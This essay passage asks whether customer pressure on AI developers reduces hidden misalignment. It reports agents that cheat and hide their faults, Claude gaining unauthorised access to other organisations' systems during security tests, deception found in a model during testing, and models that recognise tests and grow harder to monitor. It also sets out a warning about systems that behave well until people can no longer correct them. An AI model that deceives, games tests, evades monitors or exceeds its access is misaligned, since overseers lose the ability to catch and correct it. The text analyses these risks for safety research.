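Customers see ten cases of cheating from the first developer's agent and none from the second's, so they prefer the second, which cheats about four times as often. These customers dislike cheating and act on what they know, so claim 1 can be true even when customers choose the worse product. The figures are invented and show only that this is possible. How often it happens depends on how easily training teaches a model to hide a fault instead of correcting it.

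The outcome Christiano warns of would require a system to do much more than cheat at code. It would have to behave well while people could correct it, and then be capable enough to act against them when they couldn't. His three-year estimate is only an expert's forecast. But customers who judge systems by how they seem would do little to prevent this outcome, because such a system would have an excellent commercial record.

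### Whether visible repairs help with hidden faults

Supporters reply that the tools developers build to fix visible faults also find hidden ones. Customers want agents that stay within their permissions, so developers build monitors, secure test environments and better alignment tests. A monitor that stops an agent from deleting a customer's database could also catch an agent tampering with the developer's own research.

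GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example in their favour, because OpenAI found the model's deception in testing, before any customer could complain. Hidden faults may also share causes with visible ones. If training makes an agent generally more honest, it should reduce the lies that nobody would catch as well as the ones that people do catch.

Anthropic's search of its own records also supports the reply. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but this search missed a set of records that contained the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant.

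The larger search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious. Customers could not have reported any of them, and nobody could have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts so quickly without a capable model to read them. A product that companies buy for ordinary work therefore helped check for hidden misalignment.

But the fourth case dated from January, and Anthropic did not find it in its own records until August. The search found the four known cases again, so it could detect incidents of that kind, but this does not show how many subtler ones it missed. The incidents are also an imperfect example of misalignment, because the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access.

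In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames the incidents partly on weak security and partly on two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier reports on its models, but it kept selling the models and its revenue kept growing. Most customers have probably never read those reports, and the tendencies may rarely have caused trouble in ordinary work.

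Some evidence fits the doubters' view better. Claude Mythos 5.2 misbehaved in fewer sandbox tests than earlier models but suspected more often that it was being tested. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found its models harder to monitor as they become more capable. OpenAI explains that monitoring works better when a model states its intention to cheat in its written reasoning. Customers judge a model mainly by its results, so they put little pressure on developers to keep such intentions visible in its reasoning.

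Greater capability could explain all of this without any selection by the market. A more capable model may be better at both following instructions and recognising a test, even if no customer influenced its training. The doubters need evidence that training against the faults customers report makes the remaining faults harder to find.

To test both views, researchers could plant hidden faults in several models, then train some of the models to stop misbehaving in ways that customers complain about. Other researchers, who didn't know what the faults were, would look for them with the tools that developers already use. The results would support the reply if the hidden faults became rarer or easier to find after the training, and would support the doubters if complaints fell while the hidden faults remained or became harder to find.

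Developers have little commercial reason to run such experiments, because the results would mostly concern faults that customers don't know about. Delaney and colleagues found hardly any published work of this kind. Anthropic used adversarial training processes in its *Risk Report*, which suggests that this has begun to change, though the company concluded from them only that severe hidden misalignment was "somewhat unlikely".
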